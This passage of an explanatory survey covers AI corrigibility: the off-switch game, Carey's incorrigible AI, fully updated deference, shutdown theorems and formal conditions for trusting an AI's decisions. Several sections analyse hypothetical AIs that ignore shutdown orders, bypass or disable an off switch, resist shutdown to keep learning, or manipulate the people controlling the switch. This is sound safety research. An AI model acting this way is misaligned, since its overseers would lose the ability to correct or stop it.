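This limit is about 31% for the first assistant and 1.2% for the second. For any positive ε, an AI that is confident enough will act without asking.

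The assistant may be right not to ask, just as an AI may be right to overrule a principal who makes many mistakes. Neth accepts this if the AI's *prior* (its beliefs before it hears from her) is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who cannot write down people's preferences correctly, and writing down a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Telling the AI that people never send misleading signals would not help much either, because an AI that believed this would be bad at many tasks that involve people.

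The prior matters most for irreversible actions. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that people would gain 10 from the plan. If it thinks they would lose 1,000 in the remaining 1% of cases, then A = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and B = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and it will wait for anyone whose answers are clearly better than a coin toss. If it thinks they would lose only 10, then B = 0.1, and it will act without asking if the answers are wrong more than 1% of the time. An AI that underestimates how much people would mind is therefore less likely to ask them.

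Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove an AI safe in this way faces a dilemma, because the assumptions needed for a strong guarantee may not be true of real systems, while weaker assumptions that are more likely to be true guarantee little. The argument doesn't show that AI systems would usually refuse to wait, but Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic and that misleading signals are too common to assume refusals would be rare.

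### An AI with the wrong model

An AI may also have a model that rules out the truth, so that nothing the human says can correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game where a programming error has this effect. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and tells the AI what to do. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

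An AI with this error always takes the risky action. It calculates that this action is best whatever the human wants, so it treats any order to do something else as one of her occasional slips. The action does harm in 5% of all games. Even if the human gives the best possible orders, the game is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05 on average. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the AI treats an order to shut down as another slip.

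Hard-coding the AI to obey the button helps because the human can then order the safe action and press the button if the AI ignores her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can bypass the button, the average is negative again. Carey tried rewarding the AI for shutting down, but an AI without the error then shut down as well and produced nothing. A reward equal to what the AI would have received by continuing worked only if bypassing the button left the AI worse off. If the AI gained even slightly from bypassing the button, perhaps by reusing its hardware, it did so.

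The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this game because the AI's beliefs about the human's values are wrong and more evidence will not correct them. Carey argues that the theorem can make a shutdown button reliable only if the AI is uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI would also need an incentive to keep the module in place, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

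An AI can also be wrong about how often the principal makes mistakes. Under the previous section's rule for noisily rational humans, the confident hotel assistant asks only users whose error parameter β is below about 10. If the assistant believes a user's β is 15 when the true value is 5, it will book without asking.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether it is good or bad for an AI to be willing to disregard instructions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that it is good. In their setup, a human who knows her own preferences gives a robot orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. They prove that a robot that has a correct model, infers her preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if she sometimes gives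 bad orders.

They then simulated robots with incorrect models. The human's preferences depended on ten features of each action, and the robot chose among ten actions in each round. Robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model omits something the human cares about can explain fewer of her orders, so it treats more of them as mistakes. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and in the long run they did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of including too many features.

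Misjudging how error-prone the human was did not affect a robot that acted on the single set of preferences that best fitted her orders. The mistake changed the scale of the robot's estimates but not which action came out best. The same mistake could change the choices of a robot that averaged over all possible preferences, which is the optimal method when the model is correct. These results need not conflict with Benavoli and colleagues' finding that an AI with a single best guess never waits, because their AI had to decide whether to ask about a new option, whereas this robot already has the human's order and can use it in its estimate.

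Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. If the model is right, a robot that uses the best-fitting preferences should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot can therefore obey for ten rounds and check whether it would have followed each of those orders if it had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

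Carey found a case in which the check fails. Suppose the robot cannot tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it means to do either. The human keeps ordering the better one. The robot thinks it is predicting her perfectly, passes its own check, and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

### An AI with nothing left to learn

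An AI that waits because it has something to learn may stop waiting once it has learned it. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection to using uncertainty as a safeguard. ("Deference" here means the AI's.)

Suppose the AI thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one, and that achieving one does nothing for the other two. If it picks a goal at random, it expects to achieve a third of what is possible. Suppose also that the humans know the right goal and would achieve 60% of what is possible on their own. Letting them switch it off is then better than guessing. But the AI could also refuse to shut down, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. Even if this plan had a 30% chance of failing completely, it would achieve 70% on average. An AI that foresees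 this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't give the AI a reason to defer. An AI that expects to learn nothing more will act on the average of the goals it still considers possible, as if that average were its fixed goal. Making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't give it a reason either, because if what people do is good by all of the remaining goals, a more capable AI could probably find something better by all of them.

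The off-switch game shows the same thing, because the amount that waiting adds, which is the smaller of A and B, falls towards zero as the AI becomes sure whether an action is good or bad. This is harmless if what the AI has learned is true. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example in which it is false. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to listen to people only until they tell it the colour.

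Russell replied in the same post. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on *assistance games*, models in which an AI tries to satisfy preferences that it has to learn. He objected that the paperclip AI must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to everything people want. A properly designed AI would start with a broad prior and gradually converge on people's preferences, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. He also argued that people might object to the AI refusing to shut down so that it can keep observing, so it should ask about that too unless refusing is certain to be harmless. And if the AI ended up with slightly wrong preferences that still gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be much better off than on their own.

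Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI's research programme on this problem, answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to have settled by then on values far from human ones. An AI with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it.

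The disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Milli and colleagues' simulations show that this can happen on a small scale, since no number of orders will teach a robot about a feature its model leaves out. Russell's figure of 99.9% also measures the error by how much people would lose, which is the quantity in dispute. Two descriptions of human values could look almost identical and still lead a powerful AI to choose very different futures.

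An AI that knew everything about human values might still have a reason to accept correction, because it could be wrong about how to achieve them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that human control is purely a disadvantage to an AI only if the AI is certain of both its goal and its own competence. Even if such an AI cared about everyone's welfare, and so had a reason not to harm humanity, it could still gain by manipulating the few people who control the switch, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total. Clark finds that the incentive reverses for an AI that is uncertain about its goal, under conditions like those of the off-switch theorem.

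### Treating the request as a warning

An AI that is confident in its plan may still change its mind when people ask it to shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses this point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under some further assumptions about rational choice, Thornley proved that an agent that cares about what happens, but not about whether it has tampered with its own shutdown button, will stop anyone pressing the button whenever it prefers what would happen if nobody did.

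Thorstad adds an earlier stage, in which a human may ask the AI to shut down. A request gives the AI evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. Suppose it thought there was a 0.1% chance that its plan would lose 1,000, and that otherwise the plan would gain 10. The plan then looks worth about 9. Suppose too that people would ask it to stop 90% of the time if the plan were catastrophic and 1% of the time if it weren't. A request raises the probability of catastrophe to

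0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8.3%,

and the plan is now worth about −73, so the AI should want to shut down.

Thorstad also argues that an AI that cares about respecting people's wishes will see a difference between shutting down unasked and ignoring a request to do so. He compares it to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. People who expect an AI to cause a catastrophe despite emphatic warnings must therefore explain why it would be so confused about human preferences, or so indifferent to them.

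The calculation depends on three of the AI's beliefs. If the AI thinks people are just as likely to ask it to stop when nothing is wrong, it learns nothing from the request. If it gives catastrophe a probability of zero, no request can raise that probability. And if it thinks the catastrophe would be a loss of only 10, it still values the plan at more than 8 after the request. Carey's faulty AI makes a mistake of this last kind, since it counts the worst outcome as the best. Thorstad replies that we need evidence before assuming such mistakes. That is a fair answer to someone who claims that AI systems will resist shutdown, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to show that a particular system won't. The argument also covers only dangers that people notice in time to make a request.

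### Ranking the switch above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds waiting into the AI's objective, so that the AI waits even if it is certain what people want. The objective is a weighted sum of five parts. In order of priority, they reward the AI for waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

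Suppose the weights are 50, 30, 22, 21 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. Waiting scores 1 on the first part and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting leads by 100 after weighting. Truthfulness can favour acting by at most 44, low impact by 21 and the task by 20. These total 85, which is less than 100, so the AI waits even if it is certain that the human will make the wrong decision.

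Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an AI with suitable weights always waits for the human when it can, regardless of what either of them knows or how often she makes mistakes. This removes the dependence on the AI's prior that Neth objected to, but it also leaves the AI unable to tell when waiting is a bad idea. A self-driving car built this way would leave the decision to an unaccompanied toddler unless its designers removed the option to wait.

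If an AI always waits for a human's decision, its safety depends on how well that human decides. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an AI can meet the formal criteria for accepting correction and still do harm on average. To show that people benefit, he assumes that the human presses the switch whenever she should expect the action to be worse than switching off, given what she has seen and what the AI has told her. He also assumes that switching off is not harmful on average.

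The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi allows for small errors in how the AI learns the five parts and in how it plans, and bounds the probability that it will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But the theorem requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with how much the AI values the future. The margin protecting the fourth part is smaller than that part's own weight, but it must also be more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the AI values the next round relative to this one. Both can be true only if γ is below 1/9, and an AI that planned ahead for any length of time would have a much higher γ. Even within this limit, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

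The AI must also recognise what counts as waiting. If it classified some way of acting without approval as waiting, the high weight on waiting would reward that mistake, much as Carey's robot passed its own check while doing the wrong thing. Nayebi suggests learning each part from measurable signals, such as how likely a language model is to stop when told to, but says these signals will need much richer data for agents that work for hours with many tools.

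Someone could also tamper with the AI and change its objective. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered AI will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop and is provably unsolvable. Inspectors can efficiently check an AI's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but an AI that passes could still break the rules afterwards.

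## The condition for letting an AI decide anything

We assume for now that the AI wants exactly what the principal wants, so it can fail her only by being wrong about the facts. The strictest test is whether she would let it make every possible decision for her before she knows what it believes. An AI passes if and only if it meets the condition called total trust.

### Copying an expert who has doubts

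On the standard view, called *reflection*, a person should adopt an expert's credence exactly. If a principal who reflects an AI learns that its credence in rain is 0.7, hers becomes 0.7 too. A principal who reflected an AI about everything would be happy to let it decide, because she would agree with each choice once she learned the credences behind it.

Reflection can fail when the expert is *modest*, meaning it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow. An AI could be modest because it is one of several models and cannot tell which is the most reliable, or because it cannot fully inspect its own credences. Dorst gives an example in *Evidence*. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think the expert is equally likely to be you or her. You then learn that the expert, whoever it is, has a credence of 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Under Reflection, you should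 adopt that credence. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should be 0.

The same thing happens with any modest expert. When the principal learns which credences to follow, she becomes certain that they are the ones to follow. But those credences give this a probability below 1, so she cannot adopt them all.

One repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the credences the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. This gives the right answer about Imani, since you would also rule her out if you learned that you were the expert. However, it places almost no constraint on the expert's actual credences, which an AI would use to make the principal's decisions.

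### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues replace the exact match with a threshold. A principal totally trusts an AI if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the AI's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the principal's own expectation. For example, on learning that the AI expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, she expects at least 10 millimetres herself, and perhaps much more. Applying the condition to −X gives the matching rule for low estimates: if the AI expects at most 10 millimetres, so does she.

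Learning an expert's exact credence can make a claim less likely. In the example with Imani, an expert who is only 50% confident cannot be Imani. Learning that the expert is *at least* 50% confident should not have this effect, because it rules out only lower credences.

X can also be the payoff of an action. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, points out that checking t = 0 for every X is enough, because we can subtract any other threshold from X. Total trust then means that, for any gamble, if the principal learns that the AI puts the expected payoff at zero or more, she does too.

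Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two states of the world, a and b. The principal gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the credences of the AI and of a second AI that gives more credence to the wrong state. The second AI is based on an example from Dorst and colleagues.

| True state | First AI's credence in a | Second AI's credence in a |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.8 |

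The principal cannot reflect the first AI. If she learns that its credence in a is 0.8, she knows that a is true, so her own credence in a becomes 1 rather than 0.8.

She does totally trust the AI. Consider any quantity worth x in state a and y in state b, with x at least as large as y. The AI's estimate is 0.8x + 0.2y in state a and 0.1x + 0.9y in state b. If t is no higher than 0.1x + 0.9y, she learns nothing from hearing that the AI's estimate is at least t, but her own estimate of 0.5x + 0.5y is already at least t. If t is higher than that but no higher than 0.8x + 0.2y, she learns that the state is a, and her estimate rises to x, which is also at least t. The same argument works with the states swapped if y is larger than x.

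Suppose she must bet on which state is true, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. Given her own beliefs, either bet has an expected value of 0. The first AI would choose correctly in both states, so deferring to it is worth 1.

With the second AI, total trust fails for the claim that a is true, at every threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.8. For instance, if she learns that the AI's credence in a is at least 0.5, she can conclude that the state is b, so her own credence in a falls to 0. If she let this AI place the bet, she would always lose 1. She would still gain by hearing its opinion, because she could bet the other way.

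New Reflection does not exclude the second AI, because that AI would be certain of the true state if it learned that its credences were the ones to follow. Checking its average credence would not expose the problem either, because its credence in a averages 0.5 over the two states, the same as the principal's, while the first AI's averages 0.45.

### Why total trust is the right condition

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an AI exactly when, in every decision problem, she expects deferring to be at least as good as choosing for herself with the credences she has before hearing from the AI. A decision problem is a finite list of options whose payoffs depend on the state of the world.

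To see that total trust is necessary, suppose it fails for some X and t. Then, on learning that the AI's estimate of X is at least t, the principal would estimate X at some m below t. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed sum s, where s is below t but above both m and any estimate below t that the AI might have. The AI takes X only when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases the principal expects m. In all other cases she gets s. Deferring is therefore worth less to her than taking the fixed sum herself.

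The second AI could be choosing between a fixed sum of 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 in state a and nothing in state b. It takes the ticket only in state b, so deferring to it is worth 0.25 on average.

The other direction is easiest to show with two options. Let X be the amount by which option 2 beats option 1. The AI chooses option 2 when its estimate of X is above 0. Under total trust, the principal expects X to be at least 0 whenever she learns that the AI's estimate is above 0. She therefore expects deferring to be at least as good as always taking option 1, and by the same argument at least as good as always taking option 2.

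With more options, an option's *advantage* is its payoff minus the payoff of whatever the AI would choose. Suppose the principal totally trusts the AI but thinks some option has a positive advantage. Then the AI must also estimate a positive advantage for that option in at least one state she considers possible, since otherwise her own estimate could not be positive. Let M be the AI's highest estimate of any option's advantage across all the states she considers possible.

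Wherever the AI's estimate of that option's advantage is M, no other option can look better to it, or that other option would have an even higher estimated advantage. The AI therefore chooses this option, so its true advantage is 0. But then, on learning that the AI's estimate is at least M, the principal would estimate the advantage at 0, which is less than M. That contradicts total trust. (Dorst and colleagues deal with ties between options in an appendix.)

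A bookmaker could exploit a principal who defers without total trust. Suppose she relies on the second AI, and the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 1.5 in state a and loses 0.5 in state b. She accepts, since she expects to gain 0.5. The bookmaker then offers the AI, acting for her, a bet that loses 2 in state a and wins 2 in state b. The AI accepts only in state a, so she loses 0.5 in either state. Dorst and colleagues show that a bookmaker can construct a sure loss of this kind if and only if total trust fails.

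### Trust and accuracy

Total trust also has an equivalent condition in terms of accuracy, which matters because developers usually test AI systems by scoring their answers. A *proper scoring rule* is a measure of accuracy on which an agent expects to do best by reporting its real credence. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. In the two-state example, the principal's credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The first AI scores 0.04 in state a and 0.01 in state b, and the second scores 0.64 in both.

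Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an AI about a quantity exactly when she expects its estimate to be at least as accurate as hers on every proper scoring rule. Molinari gives a simpler proof using a measure of inaccuracy from the philosopher Jason Konek. The measure adds up the losses from gambles that the credences favour and the missed winnings from gambles that they reject, over all possible gambles. If total trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a range of similar ones, so the principal would expect the AI to be less accurate than she is on a version of the measure that gives those gambles enough weight.

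A good score on one scoring rule is not enough to justify deferring to an AI on every decision. Here is a case from Dorst and colleagues, retold with an AI and its principal. Half the time, the AI is 90% confident that an action will succeed, and it succeeds in 80% of those cases. The other half of the time, the AI is 40% confident and the action always fails. The principal knows only that actions succeed 40% of the time overall. Her average Brier score is 0.24 and the AI's is 0.165, so the AI is more accurate by this measure, where lower is better. But suppose the action gains 3 if it succeeds and loses 17 if it fails, for a break-even threshold of 0.85. The AI acts whenever it is 90% confident, which is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = −0.5 on average, so the principal would do better by never acting.

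The principal might still have reason not to defer even if the AI did better on every yes-or-no question under every proper scoring rule. Dorst and colleagues found an example of this with three states, to which the principal gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27.

| True state | AI's credences in states 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff of a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 |
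| 3 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 |

The principal expects the AI to be at least as accurate as she is on every yes-or-no question about which state is true. Yet the AI always accepts the gamble, because it expects a gain of 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, while the principal expects a loss of 0.26. A developer could therefore find that an AI was better than its users on every yes-or-no question and still miss a decision that the users should keep for themselves. The developer would also have to test the AI's estimates of quantities, such as what a gamble is worth.

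The equivalence between accuracy and deference depends on allowing a wide range of scoring rules. Some philosophers think that the Brier score is the only reasonable one. If they are right, expecting an AI to be more accurate is not always enough reason to let it decide.

The proofs also assume a finite number of possible states. Weatherson (2026) shows in *Deference and Infinite Frames* that, without this assumption, total trust does not guarantee that deferring is best on every decision. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the AI learns only that it took at least n. For each whole number k, option k pays 2 to the power k if there were more than k flips and nothing otherwise. The principal values each option at 1 in advance. Once the AI learns that there were at least n flips, option n ties for the highest expected value, but it pays nothing because there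 were exactly n. If the AI always breaks ties by choosing option n, deferring to it always yields 0, even though the principal totally trusts it.

This example depends on payoffs that grow without limit. Weatherson gives another example with bounded payoffs, in which the principal would always defer without totally trusting the AI, but trust fails only over an outcome with zero probability. Weatherson accepts that models with unbounded payoffs may not be useful, but argues that infinite models are sometimes the better idealisation, such as when a scientist treats a quantity as normally distributed. For a decision with a finite number of outcomes, the finite theorem is enough.

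### What the AI must believe about itself

Whether a principal can totally trust a modest AI depends on how the AI handles its self-doubt. Dorst and colleagues show that total trust requires each set of credences the AI might have to be a weighted average of two things: what the AI would believe if it learned that those credences were the ones to follow, and the other sets of credences it thinks might be the ones to follow instead. The first is like a person's hunch, and the second is like their allowance for the chance that someone else has reasoned better. The AI may give most of the weight to either.

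In the two-state example, the first AI's credence in a is 0.8 in state a and 0.1 in state b. If it learned that 0.8 was the credence to follow, it would become certain of a. Its credence of 0.8 meets the condition because it lies between 1 and the only alternative, 0.1. Its credence of 0.1 also meets the condition because it lies between 0 and 0.8. The second AI's credence in a is 0.2 when a is true. This does not lie between 1 and its alternative of 0.8, so no principal can totally trust the second AI.

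The principal's own credences must also be an average of those the AI might have. Her credence of 0.5 in state a lies between the first AI's 0.1 and 0.8. If she had started with a credence of 0.9, she could not totally trust the same AI. It would always refuse a bet that gains 3 in state a and loses 17 in state b, even though she would expect to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1 by accepting. So an AI that deserves a novice's total trust may not deserve it from someone who already knows a lot.

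These conditions are easy to break. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states, in which the AI always gives the true state a probability of 0.5 and the principal gives it 1/3.

| True state | AI's credences in states 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff of a gamble | AI's estimate of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375, 0.5, 0.125 | −1 | 0.125 |
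| 3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | −10 | −4 |

The AI accepts this gamble only in state 2, where it loses 1. If the AI in state 2 moved just 0.0625 of its credence from state 1 to state 3, the principal could totally trust it. As things stand, no principal can, whatever their own credences. Herrmann and colleagues say that principals rarely have total trust in practice, and this example suggests why, since an AI can lean towards the truth in every state and still not qualify for total trust.

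### Trusting without copying

The theorem compares deferring to the AI with what the principal would do before hearing from it. She may do better still if she can see the AI's estimate and then decide for herself. Under the conditions of Good's theorem, seeing the estimate before deciding cannot lower her expected utility.

The first AI in the two-state example is underconfident. It refuses a bet that gains 1 in state a and loses 9 in state b, whichever state it is in, because the bet breaks even at a credence of 0.9 in a and the AI's credence never exceeds 0.8. Deferring to it is therefore worth 0. A principal who sees that its credence is 0.8 knows the state is a and takes the bet. State a occurs half the time, so seeing the estimate is worth 0.5 to her.

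A slightly overconfident expert can still be worth deferring to. The post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster, Alice, whose forecasts the principal expects to turn out as follows.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 of the time | Always |
| 75% | 1/3 of the time | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 of the time | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 of the time | Never |

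The principal becomes exactly 75% confident of rain when she learns that Alice is at least 75% confident. She would let Alice decide any bet on rain. But the principal's credence becomes 70% when she learns that Alice's is exactly 75%. Suppose a bet gains 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Without a forecast, the principal's credence is 40%, so she would refuse the bet and get 0. Letting Alice decide is worth 1.2 on average. Hearing the forecast and betting only when Alice is certain is worth about 1.9.

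The gap exists here even if Alice is certain of her own credences, because the principal trusts her only about rain. If an expert is certain of its own credences and the principal totally trusts it about everything, total trust amounts to reflection and the principal has nothing to add to the expert's judgement.

Philosophers similarly debate whether an expert's word should replace a person's own reasons or count as one reason among others. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some field. According to *preemptionism*, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human experts, users should set their own reasons aside. The main argument for this view is that when the AI has a better track record, users who mix in their own opinions will only lower their accuracy. On the *total evidence* view, which Lange prefers, the AI's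 answer carries a lot of weight but the user's own reasons still count.

The stakes can affect which view gives better decisions. Suppose an action is as likely to succeed as to fail. An AI predicts the result correctly 90% of the time and the principal 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the AI predicts success, the chance of success is about 95% if she agrees and 79% if she disagrees. The table shows the average value of two policies when the AI predicts success.

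| Policy | Gain of 1 or loss of 1 | Gain of 3 or loss of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Act only if she agrees | 0.60 | 1.38 |

At even stakes, the track-record argument is right. Her disagreement should not stop the action, because 79% is still well above the 50% threshold. When the threshold is 85%, her disagreement is enough to make the action a bad bet. She therefore needs to know how much weight her opinion deserves, rather than veto whatever she doubts. It would deserve less if she and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because both relied on the same faulty report.

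Lange's own objections to preemptionism concern what happens to users who stop using their own reasons. They may assume that the AI has considered everything they know. AI systems rarely show hesitation or other signs of error, so users may not notice when one misleads them. And if the AI gives no reasons for its answer, a doctor who drops her own reasoning cannot explain the diagnosis.

In practice, a user following Lange's rule mostly checks for exceptions rather than weighing reasons. The user defers unless the question is outside the field in which people have validated the AI, there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. In the example above, the principal's disagreement might meet none of these conditions, since she is less reliable than the AI and may have no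 new evidence. She would then defer at both sets of stakes, and deferring would leave her worse off when the threshold is 0.85.

Lange also argues that weighing the AI's answers helps experts keep their skills. In the example, if the principal stopped practising and her accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, her agreement would carry no information, and she could do no better than follow the AI's prediction every time.

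## Finding the decisions for which trust fails

A principal who cannot fully trust an AI may still be better off letting it make some of her decisions. To find out which ones, she can compare the AI's stated confidence on a single question, such as whether an action is safe, with how often it is right. Which decisions she should leave to it depends on the stakes, even if the AI shares her values and reports honestly.

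### Two checks

Suppose an AI reports, for each proposed action, its credence P that the action is safe. A safe action gains G and an unsafe one loses L, so the break-even threshold is t = L/(G + L). If the principal defers, the AI takes the action when P is at least t and otherwise does nothing.

Without the AI's reports, the human could not tell the actions apart, so she would have to treat them all alike. She could switch the AI off every time, which yields 0, or let every action proceed. Deferring makes sense if it does at least as well as both.

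To compare deferring with switching off, let s be her probability that an action is safe, given that P is at least t. Deferring is then worth

Pr(P ≥ t) × [sG − (1 − s)L].

The bracket is the expected value of allowing an action with credence s, which is at least 0 exactly when s ≥ t. Deferring therefore does at least as well as switching off when

Pr(safe | P ≥ t) ≥ t.

Letting everything proceed differs from deferring only for actions with P below t, which the AI would block. Let r be her probability that one of these is safe. Allowing them as well would add

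Pr(P < t) × [rG − (1 − r)L],

which is at most 0 exactly when r ≤ t. Deferring therefore does at least as well as letting everything proceed when

Pr(safe | P < t) ≤ t.

We call these the check on allowed actions and the check on blocked actions. The principal has *local trust* in the AI on this question if the AI passes both checks at every threshold. If the AI would allow everything or block everything at some threshold, one check has no cases to apply to, and the AI passes it automatically.

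Total trust covers every quantity, so one inequality implies its mirror image. For a single question, the principal has to run both checks, because excessive caution can also make trust fail. Suppose an AI rated every action at 0.3 although half of them were safe. It would pass the check on allowed actions at every threshold. But with G = 0.6 and L = 0.4, it would block everything at t = 0.4, when letting everything proceed would gain 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 on average.

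### An AI that is overconfident when it is most confident

Now suppose the AI only ever reports one of three credences, and the principal knows how often each one is borne out.

| AI's report | How often it gives this report | How often the action is then safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 10% |

In total, 51% of the actions are safe (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.03), so before she hears from the AI, her credence that any given action is safe is 0.51.

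The AI's choices change only when t passes one of its three reports, so the human needs to run the checks only at those three values. For each report, she looks at the actions that the AI rated at least that high and at those it rated that high or lower.

| Report | Safe among actions rated this or higher | Safe among actions rated this or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% (needs at least 95%) | 51% (needs at most 95%) |
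| 0.6 | 69% (needs at least 60%) | 39% (needs at most 60%) |
| 0.1 | 51% (needs at least 10%) | 10% (needs at most 10%) |

Trust in the AI fails only for thresholds above 0.8 and up to 0.95. For any threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.95, the AI allows only the actions it rates at 0.95, its highest report. Since 80% of these are safe, deferring is still worthwhile for thresholds up to 0.8. Above 0.95 the AI allows nothing, so deferring to it is the same as switching it off.

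If a safe action gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the AI allows everything it rates at 0.95 or 0.6. Deferring is then worth

0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.26

per proposal, against 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 for letting everything proceed. If an unsafe action loses 9 instead, the threshold is 0.9 and the AI allows only the actions it rates at 0.95. Deferring is then worth 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 9) = −0.3, so the principal would do better to leave the AI off.

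She might be able to narrow the problem further. Suppose half of the actions rated at 0.95 are changes to code, which are always safe, and the other half are changes to a company's servers, which are safe only 60% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, the code changes gain 0.15 per proposal and the server changes lose 0.45. If she can tell the two kinds apart, she should check each separately, defer to the AI on code and not let it change the servers.

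A decision with more than two options can be split into decisions with one threshold each if everything depends on a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the AI can do nothing, run a small trial or go straight to a full release. The trial gains or loses 1, and the release gains 2 or loses 10, so going from a trial to a release adds a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 9. The AI will run a trial if P is at least 0.5 and a full release if P is at least 0.9. Deferring is worth 0.26 for the trial and −0.3 for going from there to a release, or −0.04 in total. If the principal lets the AI go no further than a trial, deferring is worth 0.26.

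For questions with more than two possible answers, Dorst and colleagues conjectured that local trust is again equivalent to preferring to defer on every decision that depends only on the answer. They showed that the preference implies trust but left the converse open.

### Miscalibration that leaves trust intact

Local trust does not require an AI's confidence to be exactly right. Alice, the slightly overconfident weather forecaster from *Local Trust*, passes both checks at every threshold, even though it rains on only 70% of the days when she gives a 75% chance of rain.

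| Alice's forecast | Rain when she says this or higher | Rain when she says this or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 36% |
| 25% | 50% | 17% |
| 0% | 40% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.72, Alice's 75% forecasts lose money, but the gains from the days when she is certain of rain more than cover the losses. At a threshold of exactly 0.75, the gains only just cover the losses.

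The AI in the three-report example has nothing to make up for its overconfidence, because it never reports anything higher than 0.95. For trust to hold, events to which an AI assigns its highest probability must occur at least that often, and events to which it assigns its lowest must occur at most that often. Overconfidence at either end therefore always breaks trust, but more reliable reports can make up for overconfidence in between.

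Trust in Alice therefore depends on how often she gives each forecast, as well as on how likely rain is after each one. Suppose she forecast 100% on only half as many days and 0% on the other half of those days, and both forecasts were still always correct. It would then rain only about 73% of the time when she said 75% or higher. Trust would fail for thresholds between 0.73 and 0.75, although every forecast was as reliable as before. An AI that passes the checks on a mixture of easy and hard cases might likewise fail them if its users later sent it fewer easy ones.

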